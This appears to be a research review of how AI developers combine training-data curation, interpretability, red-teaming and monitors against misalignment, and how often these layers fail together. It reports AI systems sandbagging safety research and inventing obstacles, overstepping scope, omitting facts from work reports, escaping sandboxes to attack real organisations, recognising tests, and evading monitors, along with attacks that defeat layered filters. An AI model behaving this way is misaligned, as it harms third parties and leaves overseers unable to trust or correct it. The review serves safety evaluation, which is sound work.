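Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the company's case on misalignment into eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive unknown misalignment is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment of those models. In Anthropic's view, each of these four alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and together they make it "very unlikely". In other claims, Anthropic argues that controls such as monitoring and sandboxes might still prevent a catastrophe if this conclusion were wrong.

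This structure makes it hard to tell how much each method contributes. It groups data curation with post-training, as parts of how Anthropic trained the models, and red-teaming with interpretability, as parts of the alignment assessment. Even if readers knew exactly how much the assessment had lowered Anthropic's estimate of the risk, they could not tell how much of that reduction came from red-teaming and how much from interpretability.

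The argument for Mythos 5.2 comes a little closer to stating a marginal contribution. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi says the model's system card updates the earlier argument by listing what has changed. Anthropic concedes that the model's greater capabilities weaken the evidence from the alignment assessment, but keeps its conclusion because it thinks the evidence was more than sufficient to begin with. If so, the assessment could become somewhat less reliable without affecting the conclusion. But this is Anthropic's judgment about its own argument, and no experiment has tested it. The blogger tentatively agrees that the risk is low, but worries that judging each model by its difference from the last could leave an argument in use after many small changes have undermined it.

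OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a different combination: fixed tests for known failures, observation of models in training and real use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehavior. OpenAI says these methods provide stronger evidence together than any one does alone. It repeats the fixed tests on each new model, so they are good at revealing when a known problem gets worse. However, a new model may easily recognize that a scenario is a test, even if the scenario seemed realistic to an older model.

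### Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests

Interpretability can help assess whether a model behaves well because it recognizes a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well in tests for misaligned behavior in 2025, but it often stated that it was probably being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

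Anthropic examined the model's activations. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety" had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read the emails that set up the blackmail scenario. When the researchers steered the model away from these features and reran the tests, it mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more.

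In the blackmail scenario, this produced the rise from zero to about 7% that Lynch and colleagues reported. Anthropic's system card covers the effects of suppression on both honeypots like this one and longer, multi-turn audits.

The experiment helped Anthropic interpret a test result, but it did not make the released model any safer. A blackmail rate of zero could mean that the model would not blackmail anyone, or only that it would not do so when it recognizes a test. Running the same scenario a thousand more times would not show which is true, because the expected rate is zero in both cases. Anthropic could estimate how much awareness of being tested mattered in a particular scenario, while Apollo could only say that it might have mattered. Given the red-teaming that Anthropic had already done, interpretability added about seven percentage points to the estimated blackmail rate.

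That estimate could be too low or too high. If the steering left some of the model's awareness in place, the rate without any awareness would be higher than 7%. But a feature for suspicious content probably has other uses, and suppressing it could make a model more gullible or generally less careful. Some of the extra blackmail would then be a side effect of the steering. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated features with the same strength and seeing whether misbehavior rises as much.

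Anthropic ran the same kind of test on Claude Opus 4.5. In that assessment, red-teaming revealed isolated cases in which the model deceived by leaving out concerning information, and Anthropic also used interpretability to follow up by examining the model's activations. Interpretability work likewise came after red-teaming when Opus 5 fetched a web page by a prohibited method.

Evaluation awareness may sometimes make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about the test they are taking, which it calls metagaming. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, apparently in part because of what they thought the tests were measuring. A developer therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests. The models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use,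 so the tests remained useful for comparing models even though the rates they produced were inaccurate.

### Behavior, internals and outside testers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, and judged its risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. The executive summary of its system card reports mostly behavioral results, which are mixed. As an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card. In multi-turn conversations, its handling of biological weapons improved, but its handling of surveillance and influence operations got worse.

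One of these tests measured how well a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic uses such "helpful-only" versions to measure what a model could do if it did not refuse. A developer could also give the alignment tests to both the helpful-only and the standard version and publish the difference in results. This would be a rough ablation of safety training, and it would take far fewer resources than an ablation of pretraining data because the second model already exists.

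Anthropic released two newer models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9. The table groups some of the main findings on Mythos 5.2 by type of evidence. The behavioral results come from Help Net Security. The activation results come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a critical review of the system card. The last row comes from thezvi's summary of tests by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

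| Evidence | Finding on Mythos 5.2 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior in a weakened sandbox | Used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Sonnet 5.5: 5.1%; Mythos 5.1: 21%; Mythos 5: 39% |
| The model's own statements | Voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models | Fable 5.2 did so too |
| Activations | Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
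| Outside testing by METR | Probably can't fully automate Anthropic's AI research | A substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers |

Mythos 5.2's statements and activations both indicate that it is unusually aware of being tested. For the activation result, an investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools had connected the model's awareness to a specific choice or action. cheema argues that Anthropic's wording leaves the true frequency unclear and that the card includes almost no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

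The 43% score depends on a judge's reading of the activations, while the Sonnet 4.5 experiment changed the activations and measured the effect. Awareness could be present just before a decision without influencing it, and suppressing that awareness would help show whether it had an influence.

Most of the more than 1,800 sandbox scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, and the newest model almost always stayed inside, possibly because it recognized that it was being tested. However, test awareness of the kind that Anthropic measured doesn't seem to account for most of the improvement between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Their awareness scores were nearly identical, at 35% and 36%, while their escape rates were 21% and 3.3%. The comparison is indirect, since the awareness scores come from other transcripts and the models may be better at recognizing this particular setup.

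METR's finding is about what Mythos 5.2 can do, not how it tends to behave, so it can't be used to confirm or contradict the other findings. METR also tested an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. According to Help Net Security, the UK AI Security Institute and the company Frontier Design also tested the underlying model before release.

The same limit applies to Opus 5.5. Anthropic states that external testing matched its own finding that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, but that finding also concerns a capability.

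A developer's judgment can differ from outside evidence when a model is near a threshold. The Mythos 5.2 card stated that using the model internally did not double Anthropic's pace of AI research. Days earlier, METR had estimated that a newer internal model sped up research by about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3. thezvi argues that Anthropic could not confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models. The two estimates do not strictly conflict because they concerned different models, but a developer's conclusion can depend heavily on which model and period it considers.

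### Little disclosure about training data

Data curation is harder for outsiders to assess than interpretability or red-teaming. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the training data and methods of the June 2026 models as undisclosed. Anthropic's system cards include a short description of training, but it gives little detail. The one for Opus 5, for example, mentions removing duplicates and classifying documents. According to thezvi, the description in the Mythos 5.2 card does not differ meaningfully from earlier ones.

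A description this general isn't enough to estimate what curation contributes. An outsider would need to know at least what the filter targeted, how much text it removed, and how a model trained without it behaved. Anthropic has published such comparisons for experimental models, including tests of its filter for weapons information and of synthetic documents, but the results may not apply to a commercial model with different data and much more training.

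Developers have understandable reasons for saying little about data curation. Training data is commercially valuable, and a detailed description of a filter could help someone work around it. Comparing models trained on filtered and unfiltered data would also take a second full pretraining run. Developers could still publish results from smaller models trained on both versions of the data.

Anthropic is changing its data again and has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is strengthening both its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning environments to improve alignment. Anthropic has also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. If the next model is better aligned, comparing it with its predecessor will show the combined effect of these changes and any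 other differences between the models.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, a rare public example of tests stopping a release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not name the evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

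Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope or for telling the user what work it had done, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes continued a task without asking permission or used external tools when this could be unsafe. These are all findings about behavior, and none of Jain's published reasons involves the model's activations or its pretraining data. As far as the public record shows, behavioral testing therefore changed the release decision.

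The model had also become less likely to stop before finishing a task, a fault OpenAI calls model laziness. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. Training a model to push through obstacles might also teach it to push through restrictions, but OpenAI had not yet established the cause.

OpenAI plans to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It evidently expects that post-training can fix the deceptive behavior. A successful fix would not show that the behavior began in post-training, since a later stage can sometimes correct a tendency the model acquired earlier.

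OpenAI monitors its models partly by having other models read their written reasoning. In its safety overview for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade these monitors under adversarial conditions, based mostly on tests that told the model to do so. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow the model's reasoning. But Astra was also less likely than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions, and OpenAI released it.

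OpenAI released a model that was harder to monitor but behaved better in tests, and held back one that behaved worse. This suggests that OpenAI gave more weight to behavioral results than to monitorability. Two decisions are weak evidence, however, and OpenAI made the second after further incidents with its agents, when it may have been more cautious about any problem.

A later release makes the standard harder to infer. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. The fault may have been much milder in GPT-6.2, or OpenAI may have held GPT-6.1 back mainly for the other fault, its failure to stay in scope. Red-teaming also showed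 that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust its refusals before release. The adjustment partly restored its resistance.

A model can also do well in pre-release assessments and still have a problem that people notice in daily work. When OpenAI's researchers gave GPT-6 Astra safety research to do, they noticed that it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then tested it on matched coding tasks, and it met about 16% of the hidden grading criteria when the task appeared to be about improving capabilities and about 10% when it appeared to be about safety. thezvi quotes these results from OpenAI's alignment blog in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

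People using the model detected the underperformance, and a targeted behavioral test confirmed it. In most of the sessions that first raised concern, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behavior as misalignment. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model may treat such tasks as suspicious but avoid refusing them openly.

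### What the Hugging Face incident can show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised accounts on outside services and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to complete their assigned task. The incident is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguards failed together at least once. Training did not keep the agents within the limits of the evaluation, isolation did not contain them, and no monitor stopped them before they reached another company's systems.

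It is much weaker evidence about what each safeguard was worth. The chance of such an incident is a product of three probabilities:

P(incident) = P(attempt) × P(escape, given an attempt) × P(not stopped, given an escape).

Suppose the result is one in a thousand. Each of the three probabilities could be one in ten, in which case every safeguard helps. Or the model might attempt an escape only once in a thousand runs and succeed every time, in which case the isolation and monitoring are useless. A single incident looks the same in both cases. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to count both the attempts that its isolation and monitors stopped and the runs in which the agents never tried to escape.

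OpenAI's response to the incident doesn't show how much each safeguard contributes either. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, during which it improved isolation and network controls, expanded monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training and the standards it had to meet. Making these changes together was sensible, because leaving a known weakness in place for an experiment would have been reckless. But if incidents became rarer afterwards, nobody could tell which change was responsible. In September, another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, which shows that the improved isolation was still incomplete, although the improvements may still have helped.

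A separate incident occurred in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a challenge to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity requests were off, so the outcome depended mainly on the model's own judgment about what it was allowed to do.

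The number of runs is also known, so the failure rate was 21%, with a margin of error from about 11% to 35%. The rate applies only to this challenge and configuration. The same model with its usual safeguards, or without internet access, could have a very different rate.

In the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) went beyond reading the transcripts and recreated the evaluation in simulation at the institute, so that they could observe the model repeatedly without endangering anyone. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation and gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was especially prominent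 in Mythos 5.

In the blackmail tests, Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better because it recognized that it was being evaluated. In this case, the model behaved harmfully while wrongly believing that nothing was real. A developer who dismissed the behavior because the model thought it was in a test would have overlooked a failure with real victims. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

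## Whether the layers fail together

In the Hugging Face incident, training, isolation and monitoring all failed. How often such safeguards fail together depends on how much each one misses and whether they tend to miss the same cases.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose two layers each miss a share *p* of harmful cases, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the layers miss cases independently, and if it is 1, they always miss the same ones. The share of cases that both miss is

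*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

If two layers each miss *p* = 10% of problems and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.5, they jointly miss 1% + 0.5 × 9% = 5.5%. The second layer then stops 45% of what the first lets through, instead of 90%, and at *r* = 1 it stops none of it.

A small correlation between two layers' misses raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are good than when they are poor. If each layer misses 1% of problems and the misses are independent, both layers miss 0.01%. A correlation of 0.1 raises that to about 0.11%, eleven times as much.

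Two layers' failures can also be correlated when the layers have no mechanism in common. Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and both layers catch all of them. The other 20% are hard, and each layer misses half of them, independently of the other. Each layer then misses 10% of all attacks, and both miss 20% × ¼ = 5%, which corresponds to *r* = 0.44. Replacing one layer with a very different one would not help if the same attacks were hard for it too.

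When the miss rates differ, the formula becomes

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)],

and *r* can no longer reach 1, because the weaker layer must miss some cases that the stronger one catches.

### Attackers look for the shared gaps

These formulas give averages over a fixed set of cases, in whatever proportions the testers collected them. An attacker doesn't choose cases at random. If one style of request gets past both layers and makes up 1% of the test set, an attacker who discovers it can use it every time. Even an attacker who hasn't found it can keep trying. With a joint miss rate of 1%, at least one of a hundred independent attempts would succeed 63% of the time.

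*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested a layered filter on a set of clearly harmful requests. The filter reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks to 0%, but an attack that targeted its layers in turn succeeded on 71% of the requests.

Layers with different weaknesses can also fail together if an attacker exploits those weaknesses at once. For example, an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text defeated a combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

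Misalignment may involve no outside attacker, but training can unintentionally carry out a similar search. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes every check, the remaining problems will tend to be ones that no check can detect. Evaluation awareness is another possible common cause of failure, since a model could pass several kinds of behavioral test because it recognizes that it is being tested.

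### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

No published study seems to have measured *r* among data curation, interpretability and red-teaming as whole layers. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) approach the broader question theoretically. They point out that ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing would have a one in ten billion chance of all failing together if their failures were independent, but a 10% chance if their failures were perfectly correlated. They then list conditions under which alignment techniques might fail and judge which techniques each condition would affect.

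Two of their seven techniques are preference training with human feedback and its variant with AI feedback. The others are:

- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will end up better than its supervisor;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge;
- representation engineering, which finds directions in a model's activations and changes them, and which includes circuit breaking;
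- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals;
- iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems and then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the technique vulnerable to the condition.

| Technique | High safety cost | Extreme or sudden capability gains | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Answers as hard to judge as to produce | Dangerous generalization |
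|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

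Human and AI feedback differ only in the risk of collusion between AIs. An AI grader and the model it is helping to train might cooperate against the developer, which can't happen when people give the feedback.

Dung and Mai consider representation engineering vulnerable to early deception because developers apply it after the model has acquired its capabilities. A model that is already deceptive by then might evade the method. However, they expect representation engineering to work against emergent misalignment, because researchers have traced that problem to persona features in the model's activations. Nadaf's experiment with removing persona directions partly supports this expectation.

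Dung and Mai conclude that relying on human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization carries high risk. These three techniques fit easily into current training, but they share five failure modes, so stacking them may add little protection. Debate and representation engineering share only one, dangerous generalization, and Dung and Mai recommend finding out whether the two can work together. They also see promise in Scientist AI and iterated amplification, though they doubt that competing companies would accept the cost.

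The table can't be used to estimate *r*. Its entries are judgments about whether a failure is possible, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Two techniques with identical rows could still fail on different occasions, and two with no "yes" in common could fail together if the conditions that defeat them tend to coincide, for instance if a sudden gain in capability also made a model deceptive. The cost column concerns whether developers would use a technique, not whether it works.

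Some entries in Dung and Mai's table don't match their written analysis. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as safe from both. They also call capability gains a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table lists this as unclear. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, and the case for it is weaker.

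The bigger limitation is that the table covers only part of the pipelines that developers use. Dung and Mai leave out safety evaluations, including red-teaming and alignment audits, and they do not treat data curation as a technique. They consider interpretability only as a way of changing a model, not as a probe or an auditing tool.

Experiments could fill in some of the missing entries. For example, the aligned documents that Tice and colleagues tested did not protect against emergent misalignment, so this kind of data curation appears to share a failure mode with four of the seven techniques.

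### Measured overlap between safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured joint failures among five safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run. One is a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for patterns, and the other four are language models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on the same 1,119 labeled actions, 560 of which should be blocked.

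| Pair of layers | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges let through nearly five times as many dangerous actions as they would if their misses were independent. By the formula above, the correlation between their misses is about 0.43.

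Yang also expresses the result as the number of independent layers that would do equally well,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the joint miss rate and *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. For the two judges, *n* = ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 ≈ 1.3, so the second judge is worth about a third of a layer. The other pairs of judges scored between 1.2 and 1.6, and the rules combined with any one judge scored between 1.8 and 2.1. A judge from another company was no clear improvement. When Yang added a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge, its pairs with the others scored about 1.3 to 1.4.

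A layer's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much protection it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting a request for human review as a miss, but they caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

The results can change depending on how referrals to human review are counted. One judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. The right choice depends on whether a competent person is there to answer.

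Yang's evidence that rules and judges fail independently is encouraging but limited. The 1.3% joint miss rate comes from only 7 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and a formal test of independence was inconclusive. The rule layer had been tuned on some of the same actions, and the rules missed 53% of a set of actions from outside their usual subjects. The evidence also includes no attackers who adapted to the safeguards, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

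It is also unclear why the judges fail together. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of their excess joint failures to hard cases, depending on how difficulty is measured, and says the remainder does not prove a shared mechanism.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated attack separately against each of seven jailbreak defenses. Excluding the one strong classifier, the correlations between pairs of defenses ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Repeated attacks on the undefended model had a similar correlation of 0.62. Most of the apparent overlap between defenses comes from the requests themselves, because a model answers some harmful requests much more readily than others. After the researchers accounted for this, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17.

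They also warn that such a correlation does not belong in the joint-failure formula. Their attack generated a different prompt for each defense, so the result shows whether an attacker can get the same harmful request past both defenses separately, but the formula requires the share of identical prompts that get past both. Neither figure predicts an attacker's success against the full stack, where a single prompt has to get past every layer in sequence. Whenever the comparison was precise enough to tell, combining the separate results underestimated that success.

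### Models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models to write training data, judge the results and test the finished model. When one model does all these jobs, as Claude often did in Anthropic's experiments, its mistakes can affect every stage. Using a different model for each job helps only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models both got a question wrong on the smaller leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

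When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or shared a basic design. Accurate models also tended to share mistakes even when they had neither in common. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

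Random choice is a weak baseline, because people and models both choose some wrong answers more often than others. But whatever the reason models agree on wrong answers, the agreement makes it harder for a developer to use one model to catch another's mistakes. Kim and colleagues showed this by using some of the models to grade others without an answer key. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

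Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied the same problem with open-ended answers. They measured the similarity of two models by

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. Across nine judges and 39 models, the judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

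In one case, Qwen2.5-72B graded 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, Llama did better, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

When a weaker model labeled training data for a stronger one, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. A model may therefore improve less when its training data comes from a near copy of itself.

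Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, finding an independent judge will become harder as models improve. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the study measured similarity using multiple-choice questions. Goel and colleagues also note that their results are correlations and don't show that similarity causes the biased scores.

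Adding more judges only partly solves the problem. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they are worth about

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would almost never all have been wrong together. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts the value of ten judges at 3.5 independent ones overall and 2.9 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of safety preferences. That last figure is the closest of these to alignment work, and it suggests that judges share mistakes about safety as well as about exam questions. How far this carries over to hidden misalignment in a commercial model is unknown.

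### Data that would measure the overlap

To estimate *r*, a developer needs to know whether each layer caught each case in the same test set. Overall success rates are not enough, because if two layers each miss 10% of cases, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

These results take little work to collect for safeguards that run alongside a finished model. The developer has to run every safeguard on every case, including cases that an earlier safeguard has already blocked. Ordinary operating logs aren't enough because they leave out safeguards that didn't run. For example, the logs of Anthropic's weapons safeguard contain no result from the large classifier for conversations that the probe didn't pass on.

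Data curation is harder to test alongside the other two layers because a filter acts on documents, not prompts. Researchers could plant several hundred different faults in small models by training them on known documents. For each fault, they would record whether the filter would have removed the documents, whether an audit with interpretability tools found the fault, and whether red-teamers without those tools found it. The miss rates would not carry over to commercial models, but the experiment would show whether the faults a filter misses are also the ones auditors miss.

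A test also needs enough cases to show whether the layers fail together. If two layers each miss 10% of cases, a test with 100 cases should produce about one joint miss when the layers are independent and five or six when *r* is 0.5, and chance could easily hide that difference. With 1,000 cases, the expected numbers are 10 and 55. Layers that each miss only 1% would need far more cases, since even 1,000 would probably produce no joint misses if the layers were independent.

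Anthropic's browser test can't confirm the company's statement that its two safeguards fail independently. Attacks succeeded in only 11 scenarios without the safeguards, which is too few to distinguish independence from moderate overlap, even if Anthropic published what each safeguard did in those scenarios.

Researchers would also need to repeat each test, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did, and to attack the whole pipeline in a separate test. Yang has published every layer's verdict on every action, and Goel and colleagues urge developers to release results for individual questions alongside benchmark scores.
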